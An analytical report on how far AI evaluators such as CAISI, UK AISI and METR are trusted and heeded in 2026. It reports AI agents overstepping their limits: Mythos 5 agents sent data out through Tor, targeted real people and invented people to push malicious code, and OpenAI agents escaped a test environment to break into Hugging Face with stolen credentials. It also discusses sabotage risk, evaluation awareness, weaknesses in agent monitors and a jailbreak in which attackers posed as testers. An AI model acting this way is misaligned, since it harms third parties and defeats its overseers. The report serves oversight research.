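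The Associated Press overstated the pause when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of the centre's work includes later assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps its users. The pause seems to have been partial, which may hurt CAISI's reputation more than publishing nothing would. Every model assessment on the list from after June covers a Chinese model, so readers learn about the faults of Chinese models but have to guess at those of American ones. Khanna complained that even for Chinese models, CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship.

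### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter because the government privately informs one company that export controls apply to its product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of such controls on AI models unprecedented. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

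The government published no evaluation to justify the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government also did not publish the letter, its reasons or its legal basis. NIST's list of CAISI's work has no model assessments between those of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and GLM-5.2 in July.

An unpublished evaluation may exist. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified to a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said that the assessment function was elsewhere in the department and mentioned CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). In that answer he did not say that CAISI had tested the models and found them too dangerous. He would neither confirm nor deny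 a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards, but said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call".

Anthropic disputed the finding as it understood it. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had given only a verbal description of one narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities.

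Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this account, and outsiders can't check it against the government's. The two sides may also have been arguing about different dangers. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos (*They screwed us*, 2026). Testing Fable's safeguards could not settle whether Anthropic had chosen its customers badly.

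Because so little information was public, people judged the order by who had issued it. In February the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was now targeting the company. Axios's sources described personality clashes and ideological differences. None of this shows that the security concern was false. A careful government evaluator could have found a real problem that the government then handled vindictively, and a published summary of the tests would have helped people separate the finding from the government's response to it.

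On the scale of uptake, this was a drastic change of decision. Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of receiving an assessment it thought was wrong. The letter was legally binding, so Anthropic had to comply whether or not it believed the evaluator was neutral. METR, by contrast, can influence a release only if the developer finds its work credible or fears the publicity. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

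### The framework that nobody outside can read

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. It also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to run a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers, according to Budd.

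The order says that it doesn't authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the letter to Anthropic created one anyway. Two weeks after that letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then waited for approval before the full launch in July. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the programme as involuntary preapproval, so the criticism doesn't come only from a left-leaning think tank that might be expected to distrust Trump. Kessler more or less confirmed the threat when he told the House committee that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's path.

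The administration finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but has not released it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). There are good reasons to keep some of it secret, since publishing the exact hacking tasks would help developers train for the test and might help attackers. But the government could, without revealing the tasks, publish who decides, what kind of result blocks a release and how a company can appeal. Until it does, outsiders cannot check whether it treats Anthropic and OpenAI the same way, and even a fair process will look like favouritism to whichever company loses.

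### UK AISI reports on its own accident

UK AISI handled an awkward finding about the same model, Mythos 5, very differently. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AI agents had been trying to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, and some had targeted real people and organisations. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour and published an account of the incident on 4 August.

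UK AISI had run the challenge 122 times with several models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of actual harm.

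UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) criticises the institute as well as the models. Staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and they had no live monitoring designed for the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. The institute had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

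These admissions make the report more believable, because an institute that wanted to frighten people about Mythos 5 would have left them out. They also limit what readers can conclude from the results. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run out of 35. The other nine runs with such actions were among the 43 that involved Mythos 5, or about 21%. But some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the runs weren't independent and the 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way.

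Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators still suspected a stunt to show off the power of the developers' tools. This theory has the same weakness as Bass's theory about METR, since any alarming result would confirm it. It also fits badly with a report in which the institute blames its own set-up.

According to UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI responded by working with it on the investigation. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules and helped remove what they had left behind. UK AISI changed the most, promising tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. In terms of uptake, the finding was at least acknowledged and the test method corrected, and the institute achieved this without the power to compel companies to act.

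UK AISI has ties to the developers whose models it tests. It calls itself their "trusted testing partner", and it needs that trust to get models with the filters off. It also said it intended to have METR, which it helps to fund, independently review the incident. METR would refuse such money from an AI company. The review could still be honest and useful, but a reviewer UK AISI didn't fund would have convinced more people.

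### What the institutes agreed to disclose

Both institutes belong to the network of ten that Adan and colleagues studied, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like CAISI, it has dropped "safety" from its name. In 2026 it met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, meant mainly for third-party evaluators.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators decide what they are measuring before they start and state this in their reports. They should also explain why they chose each test and what it leaves out. If they adjust their prompts or scoring along the way, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guide also allows private test questions, which supports CAISI's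 use of PortBench.

CAISI's report on V4 Pro does quite well by this standard, since it gives the settings, computing budgets, weighting rule and formula. The letter to Anthropic gave the company no method to examine. But the guide covers only automated tests of models, mostly of their capabilities. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, which were what the disputes over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were about. Its chapters deal with choosing, running and debugging tests, and none is devoted to who may stop an institute from publishing.

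Canada's institute went further than the network on publication and argued for "maximum transparency", as summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would state their purpose and methods openly and withhold only what could cause harm or spoil the test, such as details of jailbreaks or questions about biological weapons. The French institute advised evaluators to settle first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. If the Commerce Department had done that in public before June, Anthropic could have argued about whether its model met the criterion, and its customers could have followed the argument. Both are proposals by individual members, and the network has no evident way to make the American government follow them.

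### Public or private evaluators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine auditing systems from other industries to consider who should evaluate advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, because the risks are severe, the information is sensitive, and developers' claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public oversight could handle tests that need only ordinary access, as well as reviews of a company's security and management.

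The argument about sensitive information is strong because a government, unlike a nonprofit, can classify a result and compel a company to cooperate. But Stein and colleagues also think that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of staff. CAISI's $10 million would pay 200 people $50,000 each, with nothing left for computing power.

The events of 2026 showed that an institute inside a ministry can lose its director in four days and its permission to publish in an afternoon. This political risk also matters for proposals to have CAISI license IVOs. Hatheway would prefer a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with stable funding from government and philanthropy, that tests models before and after release and publishes everything. No minister could silence all of them at once. They would still need developers' permission to access unreleased models, and Hatheway doesn't explain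 who would force a company to give it.

A mixed system could let each kind of evaluator check the other. Government testers would have legal access and classified knowledge, and outside institutes would repeat the parts of the work that are safe to share. CAISI and UK AISI have already tried a version of this across borders in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, which NIST (2026) released in July. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. American officials might want a Chinese model to look dangerous, but they would have had to persuade a British institute to go along. This check is weak because the two governments are close allies, and they haven't published a similar joint report on an American model since the renaming.

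## What AI developers did with outside findings

Anthropic could not ignore the Commerce Department, but developers can ignore METR, so their responses to METR's findings are better evidence of what persuades them.

### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, meaning act on its own in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the data that later models learn from, or skewing decisions inside a government. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

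METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, dated 11 February and 3 March. It saw material that the public did not, including five passages that Anthropic had removed, a draft of an internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the March version, METR graded 15 of Anthropic's claims. It agreed or mostly agreed with 14, including the main conclusion, but found significant problems in the reasoning behind seven.

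METR's main worry was evaluation awareness, a model noticing that it is being tested. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios to find out whether Opus 4.6 would misbehave. METR expected models to recognise such scenarios, and good behaviour from a model that knows it is being watched is weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. The one claim it wouldn't endorse was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's testers.

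METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence on how much the model could do by itself. Anthropic mainly cited a small survey of its own employees. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably pick up a dangerous ability as it emerged, and complained that Anthropic had made few testable predictions about long tasks.

METR admitted that it would have been less confident in its agreement if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it released the model. Because the review came after the release, it could only change the document, unless Anthropic was prepared to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

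Anthropic revised the document. METR expected the public version to be much like the text it had received on 3 March, which would put the review at the third degree of uptake, a corrected document. But the revision can't have dealt with METR's main objection, because METR described that objection in the same words in its summaries of both reviews.

### Objections that METR dropped

METR marked several places in its review where it had softened or dropped an objection after Anthropic explained something in private correspondence.

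Anthropic used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. METR first rated the lack of information about this scan a significant issue. Anthropic then sent more results and disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, though staff had done a basic check of those by hand. METR then downgraded the issue to minor. It dropped another objection after Anthropic explained why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models did.

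Anthropic's report includes none of these explanations, so readers know that METR was satisfied but mostly not why. Outsiders can't tell whether METR was right to drop its objections or had become too lenient without noticing, through the gradual pressure that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues described among auditors.

An exchange between Anthropic and METR suggests good faith on both sides. Anthropic had published a high score for Opus 4.6 on a test of whether a model can carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performs worse than reported. Anthropic stood to gain from the correction because it made the model look less dangerous, but the company also had to admit a mistake. METR's response seems right. It became slightly less worried about the ability and slightly more inclined to expect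 uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR published both reviews and recommended the one of the February version, because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Readers who suspect METR of leniency can compare the two. METR also assessed the five removed passages. Anthropic had labelled four of them intellectual property and one a matter of public safety. METR thought that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, although it believed that Anthropic could release part of one passage with little harm.

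### A missing survey answer

METR was harsher about another Anthropic document, the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 risk report. In it, Anthropic assessed the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could cause a catastrophe by automating research in some field. The company called this risk very low, citing a survey of how its staff used the model.

METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR also considered the sample too small, so a single answer could matter. It objected to the survey's framing and coarse answer choices, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate responses to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

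METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had considered only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. Since METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument, both Anthropic and its critics could cite part of the verdict in their support.

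Anthropic again planned changes, and METR again expected them to appear in the public version. But even after taking the planned changes into account, METR found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. At best, this is partial uptake of the third degree.

METR's objections required very different things of Anthropic. Correcting a miscounted answer takes almost no effort, and Anthropic could confirm the mistake from its own records without trusting METR. A larger survey takes staff time, and an argument that covered partial automation might have led to a less comfortable conclusion. A developer that readily accepts easy corrections hasn't yet shown that it would accept a difficult one, whoever the evaluator is.

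### More access, less evidence in public

By the autumn METR was studying a more sensitive subject, how much AI was accelerating AI research inside Anthropic. METR's report came out on 5 November, but Anthropic removed from it most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had removed material and say whether its findings depended on that material. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and warned that some of the removed evidence was hard even to describe without revealing it.

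In the spring, the removed passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, but in November they contained most of the basis for those conclusions, even though METR had deeper access by then. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were quite unsure about it. A reader who could see the same material might reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

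According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report still raised concern outside the company about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation. Anthropic's own response is harder to judge. The company allowed METR to publish the conclusions, but that does not show that it agreed with them.

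### Four companies in one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, and all four companies collaborated closely. The researchers studied what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies before anyone outside knew the models existed. METR's David Rein worked inside Anthropic as a red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and found several.

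According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that AI models at all four companies could start a "minimal rogue deployment", in which a model runs without permission in pursuit of its own goals. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, so its praise for the report will not impress those who object to the people METR associates with.

The four competitors may have helped produce such an unflattering result partly because METR reported the same weakness at all of them, so none could use it against the others. A company that had to face the finding alone would have had more reason to dispute it. This explanation is only a guess, and a company can cooperate with an evaluator and then ignore the results.

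Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the report to argue for deeper access, citing it for the point that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain if companies accepted this argument. The point is still a good one, because an evaluator who tests only the finished model can't find out whether the company monitored it during development.

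### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for information they needed for a task. Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. According to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the investigators read thousands of logs and used laptops that the company supplied. METR published a detailed report in late August. It counts in OpenAI's favour that METR could publish at length about an embarrassing accident only weeks after it happened.

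After METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, OpenAI reached a preliminary agreement with METR for another such assessment, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes. This also suggests some willingness to hear bad news, since a company that wanted to suppress the results probably wouldn't have asked for more. OpenAI thereby acknowledged that METR's work was worth repeating, but the public can't tell from the agreement which weaknesses, if any, it fixed.

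### What the chief executives promised

The most visible response to the incident was a set of promises to let in outside evaluators. After Amodei proposed that leading companies do so, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Elon Musk also supported the proposal, which IT之家 called a rare moment of unity among the three rivals.

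Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's October summary, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This commitment is much weaker than Altman's, because a company could meet it by hiring an auditor who sees only finished models. An evaluator with an employee's access would see how the company trains its models and what its staff worry about.

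Neither promise required a developer to act on what evaluators found. OpenAI could give METR all the access Altman described, reject every recommendation, and still keep its promise.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information". Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

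Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not itself connect the dismissals with METR or the incident. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

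The accusations against Korbak, Wang and Balesni differ, and not all three were dismissed for passing secrets to METR. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter from the three to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says that she had received this access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with people outside the company on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and that senior people at OpenAI had known about the work.

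All three denied dealing with outsiders in ways that went beyond their jobs. They also denied leaking information about OpenAI's new models to the press. Korbak and colleagues wrote of his contact with METR that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it, and that he had made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without the specifics. Korbak may have exceeded a limit that OpenAI could reasonably set, and a company is entitled to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, even to an evaluator it has invited. Or he may have been doing what the investigation needed under rules not yet written down. The three have an obvious interest in the second account, as OpenAI does in the first.

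The effect on evaluators may not depend much on the answer. If employees believe a colleague lost his job because of how he talked to METR, they will be more careful about what they tell METR, and an evaluator depends on employees to learn what to ask for. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The three are not neutral witnesses on this, but it would be odd if the dismissals had no such effect.

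They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety groups. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give auditors much narrower access. OpenAI kept working with METR, and in November it published fairly strict rules for contact between staff and assessors.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic acted first, giving six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team under an arrangement of 15 October. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic has no veto over publication and that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

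OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce a month later, on 16 November. Apollo's terms appear in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in posts that Mowshowitz quotes, and Transluce published its own terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their own or later models' alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work |
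| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free with approved staff; if others get in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk | The published terms don't cover it |
| What the developer may remove | Material in narrow preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
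| What the evaluator may say about removals | Their general nature, and whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

On paper, METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. But METR wrote in its November report on Anthropic that the company had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than a short list of preset categories would allow. METR may have done that work under separate terms, or the categories may be wider in practice than they sound.

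OpenAI's agreement with METR has a narrower scope than Anthropic's. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. METR decides what to look for and will see saved copies of the model, its attempts at tasks, and records from OpenAI's monitoring. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but this assessment wouldn't find problems in smaller runs.

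Goodfire's results may well have the most direct effect on what OpenAI does, because they are intended for the people who train the models. The public's opinion of the evaluator's neutrality also matters least in this arrangement.

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way, such as an engineer's remark that nobody reads a certain alert.

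Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for conflicts of interest, so the company being assessed helps decide who counts as neutral. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted report, which is valuable because any finding OpenAI keeps from the public will still reach people responsible for overseeing the company.

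OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce end on their own, so OpenAI has little need for a power to withdraw access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be agreeable, even if it takes no money. METR faces a similar pressure, though with no set end date, because Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

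### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Conversations with staff matter, she said, because they reveal an evaluator's blind spots.

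OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, the manager in charge, said OpenAI was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. She could well be right, and a small team with six weeks probably learns more from the right test records than from a million chat messages. But Altman had promised something different, and OpenAI chose which claims to put under review.

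Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had plausibly met the White House accord, which it cited, but not Altman's pledge, which it didn't mention. He was still pleased with the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to make them. His verdict seems fair. Korbak and colleagues feared that access would narrow, and that fear looks partly justified, though nothing shows that OpenAI narrowed access because of the dismissals. Its lawyers might have insisted on the same terms anyway.

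### Why developers listen to these evaluators

Developers value skill in evaluators. Anthropic put expertise ahead of independence when it listed what it requires of an evaluator. The correspondence about Opus 4.6 shows why. METR asked questions detailed enough to reveal a failed scan and a flawed experiment, and Anthropic could check each objection against its own data, whether or not it considered METR neutral.

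Familiarity with the evaluator also matters. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's reports over the previous year before its staff began working inside the company, and Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on training methods meant to stop models from scheming. Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, was a founding member of Apollo. Neither company has picked an evaluator known mainly as its opponent. Anthropic's early talks with Hugging Face come closest to an exception, but Hugging Face's grievance was against OpenAI.

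The most heavily negotiated terms are about discretion. They cover approved staff, approved conversations, redactions, and time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes. Developers do seem to demand neutrality between competitors. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each has to trust that its secrets won't reach the other. OpenAI lets METR examine its largest training run, which would be surprising if METR were controlled by Anthropic, as some critics claim.

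Neutrality in the wider sense seems to matter to developers mainly because it matters to people outside the company. IT之家 reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and that its presentation to investors dealt at length with safety. Investors and legislators can't check METR's work, so it will reassure them only if they think METR is independent. Anthropic therefore has a reason to choose an evaluator that takes no money from it, even if its engineers would accept the same finding from a paid contractor.

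Developers can also easily overrule the evaluators, because none of the agreements lets an assessor stop or delay a release. In its reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports, METR criticised Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion, so Anthropic never had to choose between METR's judgement and its own plans. Anthropic's corrections to its documents show that it listens when little is at stake. Only a case in which METR said a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic had wanted to release it would show whether Anthropic would defer to METR when more was at stake.

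The pilots at OpenAI could provide a milder version of that test. Transluce has promised to report which access requests it made, which OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI grants the harmless requests but declines those that might reveal something serious, discretion and control will look like the better explanation. If it grants both kinds, it will be easier to believe that OpenAI wants to know what the assessors find.

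## How published dangerous-capability results were received

Anthropic could check METR's objections against its own records, but most readers of a dangerous-capability result need some other reason to believe or reject it. Five results published between 2023 and 2026 drew enough response to show what those reasons were.

### Papers on bioterrorism

In 2023 the Center for the Governance of AI published a policy paper arguing that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, partly because they might make biological weapons easier to build. The anonymous blogger 1a3orn checked every source the paper cited on biological risk and concluded, in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), that none of them was good evidence for restricting open models.

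In the only experiment behind the claim, three groups of students without advanced scientific training tried to find out from chatbots how to start a pandemic. The chatbots named four viruses and gave some advice on obtaining them. No group tried the task with only a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show that chatbots made it easier. A follow-up experiment also lacked this comparison. 1a3orn thought the best evidence came from Anthropic, whose experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models and found a small but growing risk. But Anthropic published only its conclusions, and it declined to say more when Semafor covered the subject in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

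1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the groups involved, including about $1.4 million for SecureBio, where two of the student experiment's authors worked. 1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy may have funded honest research that happened to lack a control group, or may have paid for papers to cite in support of a ban it already wanted.

The criticism of the method got a fuller answer than the criticism of the funding. An author of the follow-up experiment agreed that a comparison group using a search engine would have made it much more rigorous, and that it hadn't shown that current open models increased the risk. The author still defended the worry about future models, and other commenters pointed out that the policy paper had never called existing models too dangerous. One reader of *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, a post about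 the dispute, objected to leaving the funding charge unmentioned. But that charge adds little to the case against the experiments, since a study without a control group would prove no more if a neutral body had paid for it.

A year later, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, also found that the available evidence didn't support the popular concerns. In 2025 SecureBio introduced a test that compared models with expert virologists, and OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of them at troubleshooting laboratory problems in their own specialties. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that the researchers had sent the results to the major developers months earlier, and that xAI had responded by pledging virology safeguards for future versions of its model Grok. SecureBio's outlook hadn't changed, but it now had a human comparison. The models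 had also improved a lot, and developers may have been easier to convince than 1a3orn's readers.

### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out with little human intervention.

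Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of its activity, which reached several operations per second, but didn't explain the calculation. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At the midpoints of those ranges the human did about 4% of the work, well below Anthropic's overall estimate of 10% to 20%, so the company must have counted something besides time or included other stages of the campaign. If it counted requests, any automated hacking tool would get a high percentage. The percentage is therefore weak evidence of how much harder the attack would have been without Claude.

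Some readers accepted the account. The law firm Paul, Weiss repeated its main claims, including the 80% to 90% figure, in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. The US senator Chris Murphy also took it seriously. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun wasn't neutral either, since Meta had released open models and could expect to lose from strict rules.

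Security specialists mostly objected to the lack of evidence. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that let defenders check whether the same hackers have been in their systems. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont made this complaint to CyberScoop and said the techniques were all off the shelf. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts Anthropic with the US government's cybersecurity agency, which had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese campaign. Other experts suspected that Anthropic had played down the human role, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

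Critics thought Anthropic served its own interest by disclosing that hackers had misused Claude, because the misuse made Claude look powerful as well as dangerous. Such an admission might otherwise seem to go against a company's interest. However, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had invented data and claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work. This is hard to explain as marketing, since it makes Claude look less capable without making it look safe.

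Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes a disagreement over how autonomous the operation was, which no later evidence appears to have settled. Anthropic said it had informed the authorities and the affected organisations. Any of them could have confirmed parts of its account, but none seems to have done so publicly, so nobody had much reason to change their mind.

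### Claude Mythos Preview

The argument over Anthropic's next major claim about hacking went better because outsiders could test the model. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. It considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

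UK AISI had early access to Mythos Preview, and it had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones on the same tasks. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out this advantage. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial system.

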